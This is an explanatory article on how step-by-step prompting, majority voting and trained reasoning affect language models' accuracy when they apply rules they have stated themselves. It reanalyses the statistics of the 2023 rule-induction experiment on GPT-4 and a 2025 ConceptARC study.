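# Step-by-Step Prompting and Majority Voting When Language Models Apply Rules They Have Stated

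## Rules, prompting methods and measures

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, write programs and work through problems. Such a model can often state a correct rule for a task and then misapply it to the next case. To reduce these errors, users commonly ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, or ask it the same question several times and take the majority answer. Both methods raise scores on many tests, but step-by-step reasoning lowers them on some.

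For example, a user might give a model three lists with their outputs: [3, 8, 5] becomes [3], [2, 9, 4] becomes [2], and [6, 1, 8] becomes [6]. The first two examples fit both "keep the first item" and "keep the smallest item", but the third rules out "keep the smallest item". The model writes "keep the first item", and the user supplies a new list, [7, 4, 9, 2]. The correct output is [7].

Rule induction means working out a general rule from a few input-output examples, and rule application means using a given rule to produce the output for a new input. A wrong output on the new list could come from a failure of either one. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which opens with much the same list example, separates the two by passing the model's written rule to a symbolic interpreter. This is an ordinary program, such as a parser or Python, that carries out a written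 rule exactly. If the rule is in English, a model first translates it into code. The interpreter never receives the original examples, so the rule must contain everything it needs. If the interpreter returns [7] and the model, working from the same rule, returns [4], the induction succeeded and the application failed. The application gap is the accuracy lost when the model, rather than the interpreter, applies the same rule. The paper reports a large gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.

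### Written text as working memory

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, both the user's and its own, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Every run uses the same number of layers, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one before the answer begins.

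Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way around this limit by having the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the final answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0, and finally the answer, 86. The network does not have to hold the carried 1 internally, because it is in the text and later steps can use it through attention, the mechanism by which these networks draw on earlier tokens. The model also runs through its layers again for each token it writes.

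With four worked examples in the prompt, using a scratchpad raised accuracy on evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits failed completely on nine- and ten-digit sums without a scratchpad, but with one they improved as their size grew. The most relevant test here used programs, since a program is an exact rule. Nye and colleagues started from the observation that models could write programs whose results they could not predict. On small synthetic Python programs, a model further trained on line-by-line traces of the variables got 41.5% of results right, against 20% for a model trained to predict the result directly. With only 374 human-written programming tasks to learn from, though, direct prediction did better, getting 10% right against 5% for the scratchpad. The scratchpad also grows with the computation, and a survey, *Complex Problem Solving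 in Large Language Models* (2026), describes it as hard to use reliably over long sequences.

### Direct answering, chain of thought and voting

Direct answering means prompting a model to answer without writing any reasoning first. In the list case, the prompt contains the rule, the new list and perhaps a cue such as "The answer is", and the model's next tokens are the answer. A prompt is few-shot if it also includes a few solved examples and zero-shot if it includes none.

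A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For the new list, it might read "The items are 7, 4, 9 and 2. The first is 7. The output is [7]." In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) inserted a worked solution between each example question and its answer in a few-shot prompt. The model followed the pattern and wrote its own solution to the new question before answering. They used the same eight hand-written examples for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models. They claimed that prompting alone could bring out reasoning in a sufficiently large model.

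The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. On problems that take a single step, the change was very small or negative, which matters for a rule as short as "keep the first item". Wei and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning; in the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both left accuracy at about the level of direct answering. Those models therefore needed to write actual reasoning before the answer, since extra tokens alone were not enough.

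In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced worked examples, which take effort to write, with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". This method, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the instruction, and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt adds that reasoning to the first, followed by a cue for the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A parser then takes the first number in the reply, or the first capital letter if the question is multiple choice.

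Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues read this as evidence of broad, untapped reasoning ability. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%. An automatic search in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) later found a longer sentence that reached 82.0%.

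Some of the other gains are less certain because the score for direct answering depended on the answer cue. On a coin-flip task, direct answering scored 12.8% with one cue and 53.8% with another, compared with 91.4% for step-by-step prompting. On MultiArith, the direct-answering score changed only slightly with the cue, to 22.7%. Step-by-step prompting did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions, and on CommonsenseQA accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. In the arithmetic transcripts, the model sometimes reached the right answer but kept writing and ended with a wrong one.

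Wei's and Kojima's experiments both used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, so one prompt yields one text. Voting requires varied texts, which the software produces by drawing tokens at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts the odds: the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.69 and 0.31. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

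Self-consistency means sampling several answers to one question and keeping the most frequent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set it out in this order:

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought.
2. Sample many complete responses independently. They drew 40 per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
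3. Extract the final answer from each response, set the reasoning aside, and return the answer that occurs most often.

If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the extracted answers, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose five responses to the list question end in [7], [7], [4], [7] and [2]. The vote returns [7], with three of five. Each response counts equally, and weighting by the model's own length-adjusted probability for each response gave almost the same accuracy. The method requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays.

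Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do, even when their steps differ. If a wrong answer is the most common, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. On GSM8K, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, and in most of their experiments five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain.

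"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tests voting where chain of thought lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answering, 81.0% with a chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over chains of thought. The paper therefore calls self-consistency a reliable way to add reasoning. However, the comparison is between a vote over many samples and a single direct answer, and a vote over direct answers might also have improved accuracy.

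### From a prompt to a setting

In 2022, users had to ask a model to reason, but developers now train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

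The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model under training, R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between two designated tags. The software then compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

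If all 16 responses keep to the format and four are correct, each correct one gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. During training, the responses grew much longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, so this kind of training puts no direct pressure on the text to describe accurately how the network reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rule or chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer, and a high AIME score does not measure it.

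Majority voting still helps models trained to reason. It raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%, and OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one response and 83% with a vote over 64. These models also still use written text as memory. In a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvement from trained reasoning comes from longer contexts, not deeper computation per token. However, DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts, which the original step-by-step method used, consistently lowered R1's performance, and that R1 still reasoned more than necessary on simpler questions.

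Many current models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes a parameter for reasoning effort whose values depend on the model. Microsoft's reference page, *ReasoningEffort type*, lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.1, which turns reasoning off, and notes that earlier reasoning models lack that value. As of 2026, OpenAI offers "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, but the lowest value listed in *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for its most capable model, is "low". A researcher can therefore compare Terra with and without reasoning. Asking Astra for an immediate answer may shorten the visible reply but leave hidden reasoning in place, so the experiment would compare less reasoning with more.

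### Raw accuracy and task accuracy

One rule should settle every item to which it applies, and this gives two ways to score a model. Take "keep the first item" as one task with four test lists. A model that gets three of the four right has an accuracy of 75% on that task, yet it has not solved the task. Suppose that on a second task, "reverse the list", it gets all four right. Raw accuracy is the share of individual test items answered correctly, averaged over tasks: (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%. Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which every test item is answered correctly: one of two, or 50%. Qiu and colleagues define both measures in this way. For $K$ tasks, with $a_k$ for the accuracy on task $k$,

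$$\text{raw accuracy} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_K}{K}, \qquad \text{task accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } a_k = 1}{K}.$$

Task accuracy can never exceed raw accuracy, and even a low error rate on individual items reduces it sharply. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, independently, gets all four items in a task right only about 66% of the time. Qiu and colleagues treat a wide gap between the two measures as a sign that the model got some correct answers without using the rule. This is reasonable, but a model that follows the rule and occasionally slips would also produce a gap. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments that hold the rule fixed and vary how the model answers. Such experiments can test whether written reasoning and voting make a model better at applying a rule, and in which tasks the reasoning makes it worse.

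## The 2023 experiment on models applying their own rules

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 work out rules from examples, then compared four ways of applying those fixed rules to new inputs: a symbolic interpreter, GPT-4 with a plain prompt, GPT-4 with an instruction to reason step by step, and a majority vote over five of GPT-4's answers. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor voting closed the application gap. On one of the four datasets, step-by-step reasoning nearly halved the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved. Qiu and colleagues gave a talk on the work at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in May 2024.

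### How GPT-4 arrived at its rules

Each task has some seen examples, which the model studies, and some unseen ones, which serve as test items. The search for a rule runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads the seen examples and proposes *N* candidate rules.
2. The symbolic interpreter applies each candidate to the seen examples, and the software keeps the candidate that gets the most of them right.
3. If that candidate gets them all right, the search ends. Otherwise GPT-4 receives its rule back with the examples it failed on, each with the expected and the actual output, and proposes *N* new candidates.

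The search also ends after *T* rounds. If $h$ is a written rule, $I(h)$ the function that the interpreter makes of it, and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ the seen examples, the score in step 2 is

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[I(h)(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

Qiu and colleagues tried one or five candidates and one or three rounds, and used five candidates and three rounds for the experiments on rule application. This full search produced much better rules than a single candidate with no revision. The share of tasks the interpreter solved rose from 45% to 59.0% on ACRE, a dataset about cause and effect, and from 42.4% to 61.2% on List Functions, a dataset of list operations.

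GPT-4 rarely abandoned a failing rule. It tended to add an exception instead, changing "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is there, and if not, remove the value 2". Each exception adds a branch to follow, which makes the rule harder to apply by hand.

### Four datasets and their interpreters

| Dataset | Tasks | Seen examples per task | Test items per task | Form of the rule | Interpreter |
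|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 100 | 6 | 4 | A label for each object | Lookup function |
| MiniSCAN | 100 | 14 | 10 | Grammar | Parser |
| List Functions | 250 | 8 | 8 | English | Python, after GPT-4 translates the rule |
| MiniARC | 130 | 3 | 3 | English | Python, after GPT-4 translates the rule |

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adapts a well-known experiment with young children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called Blickets, are on it, and the child has to work out which objects are Blickets. The original dataset consists of pictures, but Qiu and colleagues replaced each object with a short description such as "blue rubber sphere".

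The following case is an illustration, not an item from the dataset.

| Objects on the machine | Light |
|---|---|
| grey cube | on |
| red sphere | off |
| grey cube, red sphere | on |
| blue cylinder | off |
| blue cylinder, green cube | on |
| green cube, yellow sphere | on |

The rule labels each of the five objects as on, off or undetermined. The grey cube is on because it lights the machine by itself, and the red sphere and blue cylinder are off because they do not. The green cube must be a Blicket, and is therefore on, because it lit the machine together with the blue cylinder, which does nothing alone. The yellow sphere is undetermined because it only ever appeared next to the green cube, which would have lit the machine anyway.

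Applying the rule requires looking up the label of each object present. If any label is "on", the answer is "on". If all are "off", the answer is "off". Otherwise, it is "undetermined". So "blue cylinder, yellow sphere" gives "undetermined", and "blue cylinder, green cube, yellow sphere" gives "on" because the green cube is labeled "on". Random guessing gets a third of the individual answers right, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that it gets all four in a problem right only 1.19% of the time.

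Two features of the dataset limit how good a rule can be. The seen examples are always "on" or "off", never "undetermined", so a rule that labels the yellow sphere "on" fits all six observations as well as the correct rule does, and the selection step has no basis for choosing between them. The rule format also allows only one label per object, so it cannot record some facts about combinations. Zhang and colleagues point out that if two objects had only ever lit the machine together, each would be undetermined, yet the pair would certainly light it.

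**MiniSCAN.** Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught people a tiny language of seven invented words. Four of the words stand for colours and three are functions that rearrange what is around them. Their language serves here as a worked illustration of a grammar:

- dax → RED, wif → GREEN, lug → BLUE, zup → YELLOW
- *A* fep → *A A A*
- *A* blicket *B* → *A B A*
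- *A* kiki *B* → *B A*

A parser interprets "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" by first splitting it at "kiki", because "kiki" applies to everything on either side of it. The left part, "zup blicket wif", becomes YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The right part, "dax fep", becomes RED RED RED. "Kiki" then puts the right part first, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The item counts only if all six colours are correct and in the right order.

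People find this hard too. They got that instruction right 70% of the time, according to a table in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021). Lake and colleagues found that when people made mistakes on instructions with "kiki", they often joined the two parts without swapping them.

Qiu and colleagues kept Lake's instructions but used new invented words for each of their 100 tasks. The MiniSCAN tasks therefore all share one grammar, so they provide less independent evidence than tasks with 100 different grammars would.

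**List Functions and MiniARC.** A List Functions task is a hidden operation on lists of numbers, like "keep the first item". A MiniARC task is a hidden change to a 5×5 grid of colours, with each colour written as a number. GPT-4 states both kinds of rule in English. Qiu and colleagues read some of the Python translations that the interpreter runs and found that they usually matched the English. A mistranslation would usually lower the interpreter's score and make the application gap look smaller.

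MiniARC has 149 tasks. Qiu and colleagues left out 19 that depend on matching particular shapes and are hard to describe in words, but the rest are still difficult to capture in explicit rules. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), which builds programs of if-then rules, solved 13.4% of the full set. GPT-4's rules for MiniARC were often long lists of conditions on single cells. For one task, people wrote that the yellow object drops and that any row it completes disappears. GPT-4 wrote which value each cell should take depending on its neighbours, so applying the rule means checking conditions for 25 cells.

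### The application gap in four models

To test application, Qiu and colleagues gave the model a rule, one new input and the instruction "Generate an output corresponding to the given input based on the rule." They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-2 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B this way. Each model applied the rules it had proposed. Each cell below gives raw accuracy, then task accuracy, in per cent.

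| Model | Rule applied by | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | interpreter | 82.5 / 59.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 |
| GPT-4 | model | 77.8 / 47.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 50.0 | 10.8 / 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | interpreter | 71.5 / 44.0 | 29.3 / 8.0 | 42.2 / 35.6 | 4.6 / 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | model | 65.0 / 25.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 36.8 / 24.0 | 3.1 / 1.5 |
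| Claude-2 | interpreter | 79.2 / 55.0 | 41.2 / 13.0 | 42.8 / 36.0 | 7.2 / 6.2 |
| Claude-2 | model | 75.8 / 43.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 36.0 / 24.8 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | interpreter | 64.5 / 29.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.2 / 6.0 | 2.1 / 0.8 |
| LLaMA2-70B | model | 59.2 / 12.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.1 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 |

Each model did worse than the interpreter on every task, except LLaMA2-70B on MiniSCAN, where its grammars failed completely and accuracy could not fall further. For GPT-4, the gap in raw accuracy was about five points on ACRE and List Functions, eight on MiniARC and 26 on MiniSCAN, where the rules require several nested operations.

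The paper's most striking result, the fall in MiniSCAN task accuracy from 85% to zero, exaggerates the problem. Each MiniSCAN task has ten test items. If GPT-4 gets each item right 67.6% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right in about 2% of tasks, so zero out of 100 is not surprising. Every task also reuses the same instructions, so a single pattern that GPT-4 always gets wrong would also produce a zero. Raw accuracy is the better guide. GPT-4 got about one answer in three wrong, compared with one in fifteen for the parser.

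On the other datasets the gap is modest and the samples are small. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured difference, and researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. If we treat the two sets of results as unrelated samples, GPT-4's 12-point gap in ACRE task accuracy is about 1.7 standard errors, and its gaps on List Functions and MiniARC are about 2.5 each. None of these gaps is decisive alone, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the gap runs in the same direction across four models and four datasets.

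Accuracy in this experiment is also an imperfect measure of how closely GPT-4 followed its rules, because the software compared each answer with the dataset's correct answer, not with the interpreter's output. On ACRE, the rules are imperfect, so the interpreter gets 17.5% of items wrong. When a rule gives a wrong answer, a model that departs from it may get the right one by luck. GPT-4 may therefore have departed from its rules more often than a five-point gap suggests.

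The way the search selects rules may also favour the interpreter. The search keeps an English rule when its Python translation gives the right outputs, but English is ambiguous, and GPT-4 might read the same sentence differently when it applies the rule directly. Another condition in the paper offers a rough check, because GPT-4 also took the interpreter's place during the search, testing its own candidate rules and then applying the winner. If ambiguity matters, GPT-4 should do better with rules chosen under its own reading, at least where the rules are in English. Its raw accuracy on those datasets was slightly higher, rising from 65.8% to 67.4% on List Functions and from 10.8% to 15.1% on MiniARC. Where the rules have a fixed format, it did much worse, falling from 77.8% to 70.0% on ACRE and from 67.6% to 46.3% on MiniSCAN. The gains are too small to settle the matter, but ambiguity could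 account for part of the gap on the two English datasets. It cannot explain the gap on MiniSCAN.

Writing a rule first still helped GPT-4 on most datasets. On ACRE, it reached 77.8% raw and 47.0% task accuracy by applying its own rule, compared with 64.0% and 28.0% when it answered directly from the seen examples. The rule helped less on MiniSCAN and List Functions. On MiniARC, accuracy was lower with a rule. GPT-4 got 33.1% of items right directly from the examples, 10.8% when it applied its rule, and 18.7% when Python applied the rule. GPT-4 evidently picked up something from those grids that its written rules left out.

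### The same rules with reasoning and with voting

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues tested whether better prompting would close the gap. They kept GPT-4's rules fixed and had it apply them using the standard prompt, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five samples. Task accuracy on ACRE was 47.0% with the standard prompt, 25.0% with chain-of-thought prompting and 46.0% with self-consistency. Neither method made much difference on the other three datasets.

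The table below gives more detailed results for ACRE, with counts calculated from the percentages. The last column shows the task accuracy that would result if errors were independent across the 400 test items.

| Rule applied by | Raw accuracy | Wrong answers (of 400) | Task accuracy | Failed tasks (of 100) | Task accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 82.5% | 70 | 59.0% | 41 | 46% |
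| GPT-4, standard prompt | 77.8% | 89 | 47.0% | 53 | 37% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 73.2% | 107 | 25.0% | 75 | 29% |

With a chain of thought, the gap in task accuracy between GPT-4 and the interpreter grew from 12 points to 34. GPT-4 also solved slightly fewer tasks than when it answered from the examples without a rule (28.0%), although its raw accuracy was still higher.

The 22-point drop is probably real. It would be about 3.3 standard errors if the two prompts had been tested on separate samples of 100 tasks. GPT-4 was given the same 100 tasks under both prompts, so the exact figure depends on how many it solved under one prompt and failed under the other, but it is at least about 2.7. Some caution is still warranted because this is the largest of 16 differences in the comparison (two methods, four datasets and two measures). The 4.5-point drop in raw accuracy is only about 1.5 standard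 errors and could be due to chance.

A small drop in raw accuracy produced a large drop in task accuracy. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 gave 18 more wrong answers than under the standard prompt and failed 22 more tasks. Each new error can spoil at most one task, so GPT-4 must have made at least 22 new errors and corrected at least four of its earlier ones.

The errors therefore became more spread out across tasks. Under the standard prompt, a failed task contained 1.7 wrong answers on average, about the same as when the interpreter applied the rule. This is expected if most errors come from the rule, because one wrong label can cause several wrong answers in the same task. With a chain of thought, the average fell to 1.4.

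A calculation based on independent errors supports the same conclusion. If errors had been independent, task accuracy would have been 37% (0.778⁴) under the standard prompt and 29% (0.732⁴) with a chain of thought. GPT-4 solved 47% and 25% of tasks, respectively. Its errors were clustered under the standard prompt, while its chain-of-thought accuracy was within sampling error of the 29% expected from independent errors. By this estimate, about eight points of the 22-point drop came from additional wrong answers, and the other 14 came from errors being spread across more tasks.

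GPT-4 answers each test item in a separate prompt, so with a chain of thought it writes a new argument each time and could make a mistake in any of them, which would scatter errors across tasks. Alternatively, the reasoning may have gone wrong on one kind of question that appears about once per task. Either explanation would result in many tasks with a single error.

The lack of improvement on MiniSCAN is in some ways more surprising than the drop on ACRE. Writing out intermediate steps should help with a grammar that has nested operations, as it did when Nye and colleagues had models trace programs line by line. GPT-4 could have written down YELLOW GREEN YELLOW, then RED RED RED, and then swapped them. But Nye's models had training or worked examples to show them what to write, while a model given a zero-shot prompt has to choose its own steps.

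The finding of "not much difference" on List Functions and MiniARC is weaker than it sounds. On List Functions, the standard error of the difference in task accuracy between two prompts is about 4.5 points. The experiment could easily miss a method that closed half of the 11-point gap, though it could detect one that closed all of it.

Voting also barely changed accuracy when GPT-4 answered from the seen examples without a rule. Five samples moved raw accuracy on ACRE from 64.0% to 65.0% and left List Functions at about 65%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature needed for sampling produced many wrong answers. More samples would probably have changed little, since Wang and colleagues got most of their gains from five or ten. The near-identical ACRE scores for the standard prompt and the vote suggest that the votes counted direct answers. If so, the experiment did not test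 whether voting over chains of thought, the method Wang and colleagues proposed, would have recovered some of the loss on ACRE.

### Explanations for the drop on ACRE

Qiu and colleagues suggest that prompting did not help because models may not really understand the rules they propose. In the main text, they state more firmly that models "fail to understand their proposed rules". In the same passage, they concede that nobody should expect a language model to execute rules as well as a parser does. Their crowdworkers wrote and judged rules but did not apply them, so it is unknown how often people would misapply their own rules on these tasks.

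A general failure to understand the rules is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's results under the standard prompt, where it reached 94% of the interpreter's raw accuracy on ACRE and 92% on List Functions. It is even harder to reconcile with the ACRE drop from 47 solved tasks to 25 when GPT-4 was told to reason step by step. GPT-4 had the same rules under both prompts, so a lack of understanding should have hurt it under both. Something in the way GPT-4 carried out the rules, or in the way the software scored its answers, must have changed. The separate debate about what would count as understanding in a language model cannot be settled with these scores.

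A more specific possible cause is the answer "undetermined", which only ACRE has. That would explain why scores fell on ACRE and not on the other datasets. Suppose the objects are the green cube and the yellow sphere. The right answer is "on", because the green cube alone turns on the light. A chain of thought that considers each object in turn will note that the yellow sphere's effect is unknown, and may end by calling the light undetermined. A model that answers in one word has less opportunity to make this mistake. If this explanation is right, most of the correct answers lost with step-by-step prompting should be cases where one object is labeled "on" and another "undetermined". Sorting the errors by the objects' labels would test this.

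The answer format is another possible explanation. After a chain of thought, the software has to find the final answer in a longer text. If it sometimes picks the wrong word, it will mark correct answers wrong more or less at random, which would fit the scattered errors that the counts suggest. But lists and grids should be at least as hard to extract as a single word, and results on List Functions and MiniARC barely changed. ACRE may still be more prone to this problem because its answers include "on" and "off", common words that can turn up anywhere in a paragraph of reasoning. Reading a few dozen transcripts would show whether the software made this mistake.

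The wording of the prompt may matter too. Kojima and colleagues found that arithmetic accuracy differed by more than 20 points between two versions of "Let's think step by step", so a result from a single wording might not hold for others. GPT-4 might have done better on ACRE if the prompt had told it to list each object's label first and then combine the labels.

The comparison of prompts also covers only one model, gpt-4-0613, which dates from before developers began training models to reason at length. The application gap appeared in all four models that Qiu and colleagues tested, and researchers have since tested newer models on rules those models have stated. The experiment's only evidence that step-by-step reasoning does harm is one drop in performance on one dataset of 100 tasks.

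## Later tests of models on rules they have stated

Reasoning models may be better than the models of the 2023 experiment at applying the rules they state. On puzzles written as text, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely went wrong after stating the right rule. Failures are much more common when the puzzles are pictures or when following the rule means operating a computer, but in those cases a model can also fail because it misreads the picture or mishandles the controls. In other experiments, models answered correctly but stated a wrong rule.

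### Stated rules and finished grids on ConceptARC

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. As in MiniARC, each puzzle shows a few grids before and after an unstated change, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The designers based the puzzles on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and meant them to be easy for people. The models received the grids either as images or as rows of numbers, one number per colour. They gave a rule in English and a finished grid in the same reply.

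The researchers graded the rules by hand. They called a rule "intended" if it expressed the idea behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. That fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and Gemini's grid was wrong. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which does not fit the examples. The grading takes some judgement, and two graders agreed on about 85% of a sample of 192 rules.

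A model that states the intended rule and follows it exactly should produce the right grid, so an intended rule with a wrong grid is the closest thing in this study to the application gap. The last column of the table gives the share of intended rules that came with a wrong grid, calculated from the published percentages. The models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python.

| Model | Form of the grids | Intended rule stated | Correct grid | Intended rules with a wrong grid |
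|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 57% | 75.6% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 58% | 55.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 46% | 60.4% | 5% |
| o3 | Images | 40.0% | 29.2% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 14.4% | 6.9% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 23.5% | 5.8% | 81% |

With text, o3 got the grid wrong for 11 of the 275 intended rules it stated. Most of its errors came from the rule. Of its 117 wrong grids, 52% accompanied an unintended rule, 36% an incorrect one and 9% an intended one. Claude did worse, getting the grid wrong for 64 of its 276 intended rules. Some of these grids were correct but in the wrong format, such as rows separated by commas. Accepting other formats would give Claude 20 more correct grids. Even if all 20 had come with intended rules, 16% of its intended rules would still have a wrong grid.

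These rates look far better than GPT-4's on MiniARC in 2023, when it got far fewer items right than Python did with the same rules. But the later task was easier in one important way, because GPT-4 received only its rule and a new input, whereas these models could still see the examples and reason privately before writing anything. A model might have worked out the grid first and then written a rule to match. Graders found that the grid matched the stated rule in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge, but a rule written after the grid would match just as well.

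Correct grids also sometimes came with an unintended or incorrect rule. With text, this happened for about 27% of o3's correct grids, 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison slightly favours people, because they saw pictures and so had no colour numbers to exploit, and because graders could not classify 19% of their rules. Leaving those rules out raises the human figure to 9%. The difference still matters for new cases, because o3's unintended rules led to a correct grid only 55% of the time, compared with 96% for its intended rules.

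### More reasoning and access to Python

Beger and colleagues also ran o3 at low reasoning effort. With text and no Python, its accuracy rose from 68.3% at low effort to 77.1% at medium effort. The share of intended rules hardly changed, going from 54% to 55%. Incorrect rules fell from 25% to 17%, while unintended ones rose from 21% to 28%. The extra reasoning seems mostly to have produced rules that fitted the examples without capturing the idea behind them.

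More reasoning may also have helped o3 apply its rules. At low effort, 20 of its 257 intended rules came with a wrong grid, compared with 9 of 262 at medium effort. That difference is only about two standard errors, and it disappeared when o3 could use Python, with a rate of about 4% at both settings. With Python, however, more effort raised the share of intended rules from 48% to 57%.

Python can serve as the symbolic interpreter, since a model can write its rule as code and run it. If these models were getting many answers wrong by misapplying their rules, access to Python should have raised their scores. With text, accuracy fell instead, from 77.1% to 75.6% for o3, 60.2% to 55.0% for Claude and 66.0% to 60.4% for Gemini. This is only indirect evidence, because the models were free to ignore Python, but it fits the low rate of misapplied rules for o3 and Gemini.

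None of these comparisons tests a model with its reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got only 14.6% of the text puzzles right, even though it was prompted to write out its reasoning. That is far below o3, but the two models differ in much more than their training to reason. Nobody graded GPT-4o's rules, so it could have failed at finding the rule or at applying it. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experimenter would have to fix a model's rules, remove the examples and change only whether the model reasons before it answers.

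### Puzzles shown as images

With images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of puzzles but produced a correct grid in 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Beger and colleagues say the models recognised an abstraction but struggled to apply it, and conclude that accuracy alone underestimates what the models can do with images.

Misreading the images probably caused much of the models' difficulty. The researchers found visual errors in 49% of o3's image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models got the dimensions of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong numbers. If a model's rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and it applies that rule to a grid it has misread, it will return a wrong grid even though it followed the rule.

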